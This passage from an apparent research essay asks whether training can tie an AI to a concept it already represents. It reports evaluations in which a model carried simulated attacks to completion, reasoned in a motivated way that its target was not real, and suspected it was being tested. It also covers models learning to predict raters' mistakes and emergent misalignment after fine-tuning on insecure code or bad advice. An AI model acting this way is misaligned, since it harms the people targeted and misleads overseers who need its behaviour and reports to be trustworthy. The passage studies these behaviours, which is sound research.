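Mythos 5 also reasoned badly about whether the person was real. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave on this question, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial world, although it was released in June 2026. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they describe their evidence for this cause as indirect. If they are right,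 the model's goal influenced how it applied the category "real person". People and an AI could then agree on what the category means but disagree about who belongs in it when the AI's task depends on the answer.

These experiments were also simulated, so a model that suspected its target was not real was sometimes right. The evidence about the models' motives comes from their written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour.

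Good behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. In another test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 took the attack to its final stage in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, which suggests it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. Newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

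### Can training point to a concept the model already has?

People who think shared concepts matter can accept all this and reply that a model can't be trained to care about something it doesn't represent. Wentworth makes a version of this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, but they would be hard to find. Wentworth therefore thinks the hard part is pointing to human values, and expects this to be much easier in a neural network that represents them simply, as networks already represent trees. Training could then connect the AI's behaviour to that existing representation.

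Wentworth gave a 70% chance that systems trained to predict the world would contain a simple representation of human values and, if they did, a 10–20% chance that training on human feedback would make an AI use it. Together, these estimates gave the approach about a 10% chance of working. The second step is less likely because feedback only approximates what people value. With enough feedback, a model can learn to predict the feedback process, including its mistakes, much like the human simulator in the SmartVault.

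Success requires feedback that is good enough to pick out the right concept but too limited to reveal its own flaws. An example with made-up numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose people label equal numbers of actions as harmful and harmless, 5% of the labels are mistakes that follow from the raters' habits, and training favours whichever method describes the labels in the fewest bits. A model that already represents harm needs 100 bits to connect the concept to its answers, plus an average of 0.29 bits per label because it can't predict the mistakes. Modelling the raters takes 2,000 bits but predicts every label.

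| Number of labels | Guessing (bits) | Using an existing concept of harm (bits) | Modelling the raters (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 129 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 386 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,964 | 2,000 |

Using the concept of harm takes the fewest bits when there are between about 140 and 6,600 labels. If the model had to build that concept from scratch, using 3,000 bits, modelling the raters would always take fewer bits and there would be no such range. Having the concept in advance makes success possible here but doesn't guarantee it. A perceptual match would reduce the bits needed only to the extent that the concept of harm depends on perception.

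Research on emergent misalignment supports the idea that training can select a concept a model already has, in this case a harmful one. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) explains that the effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of author who would give people such code without telling them it was insecure.

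*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for ways to make money quickly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after training, and found ten features that strongly controlled the behaviour. Strengthening one of them, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, while weakening it suppressed the misalignment in retrained models.

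Broad misalignment also appeared after reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer. A few scores carry much less information than thousands of written examples, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training may use a representation the model already has. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises a related argument by Soligo and colleagues that models become broadly misaligned because the broad solution is easier to learn than the narrow one.

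Nadaf tested the idea more directly on a 14-billion-parameter model. Before any harmful training, Nadaf found a small set of directions in the model's activity that distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the misaligned answers may have disappeared because the model had no bad behaviour to generalise from.

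In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four other models. The web pages that activated them most strongly were often stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same material did. This may be because a model can learn about villains from a story without acting like one, whereas training on replies connects the concept to its own behavior. The researchers point out that the style of AI-written text could also explain the difference.

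Other researchers doubt that a single concept of malice is responsible. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment was strongest on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and misalignment. The directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice (a cosine of 0.77), but unrelated after training on bad medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

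This evidence counts against a single switch between good and evil, but it still suggests that the model's earlier representations play a central role, because Li and colleagues measured distance before the harmful training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. What a model treats as similar therefore seems to affect how broadly it generalizes a lesson, as it did for Wynn and colleagues' moral learners. These experiments involve similarities between pieces of text, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI needs human-like vision.

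Training can redirect a model easily. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. This is encouraging for anyone trying to point an AI at a good concept, but a good starting point may be just as easy to undo. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an attempt to prevent emergent misalignment by changing what models read about AI during their original training. Some of these models behaved better at first, but after fine-tuning on harmful examples, their answers were about as extreme as the other models' answers.
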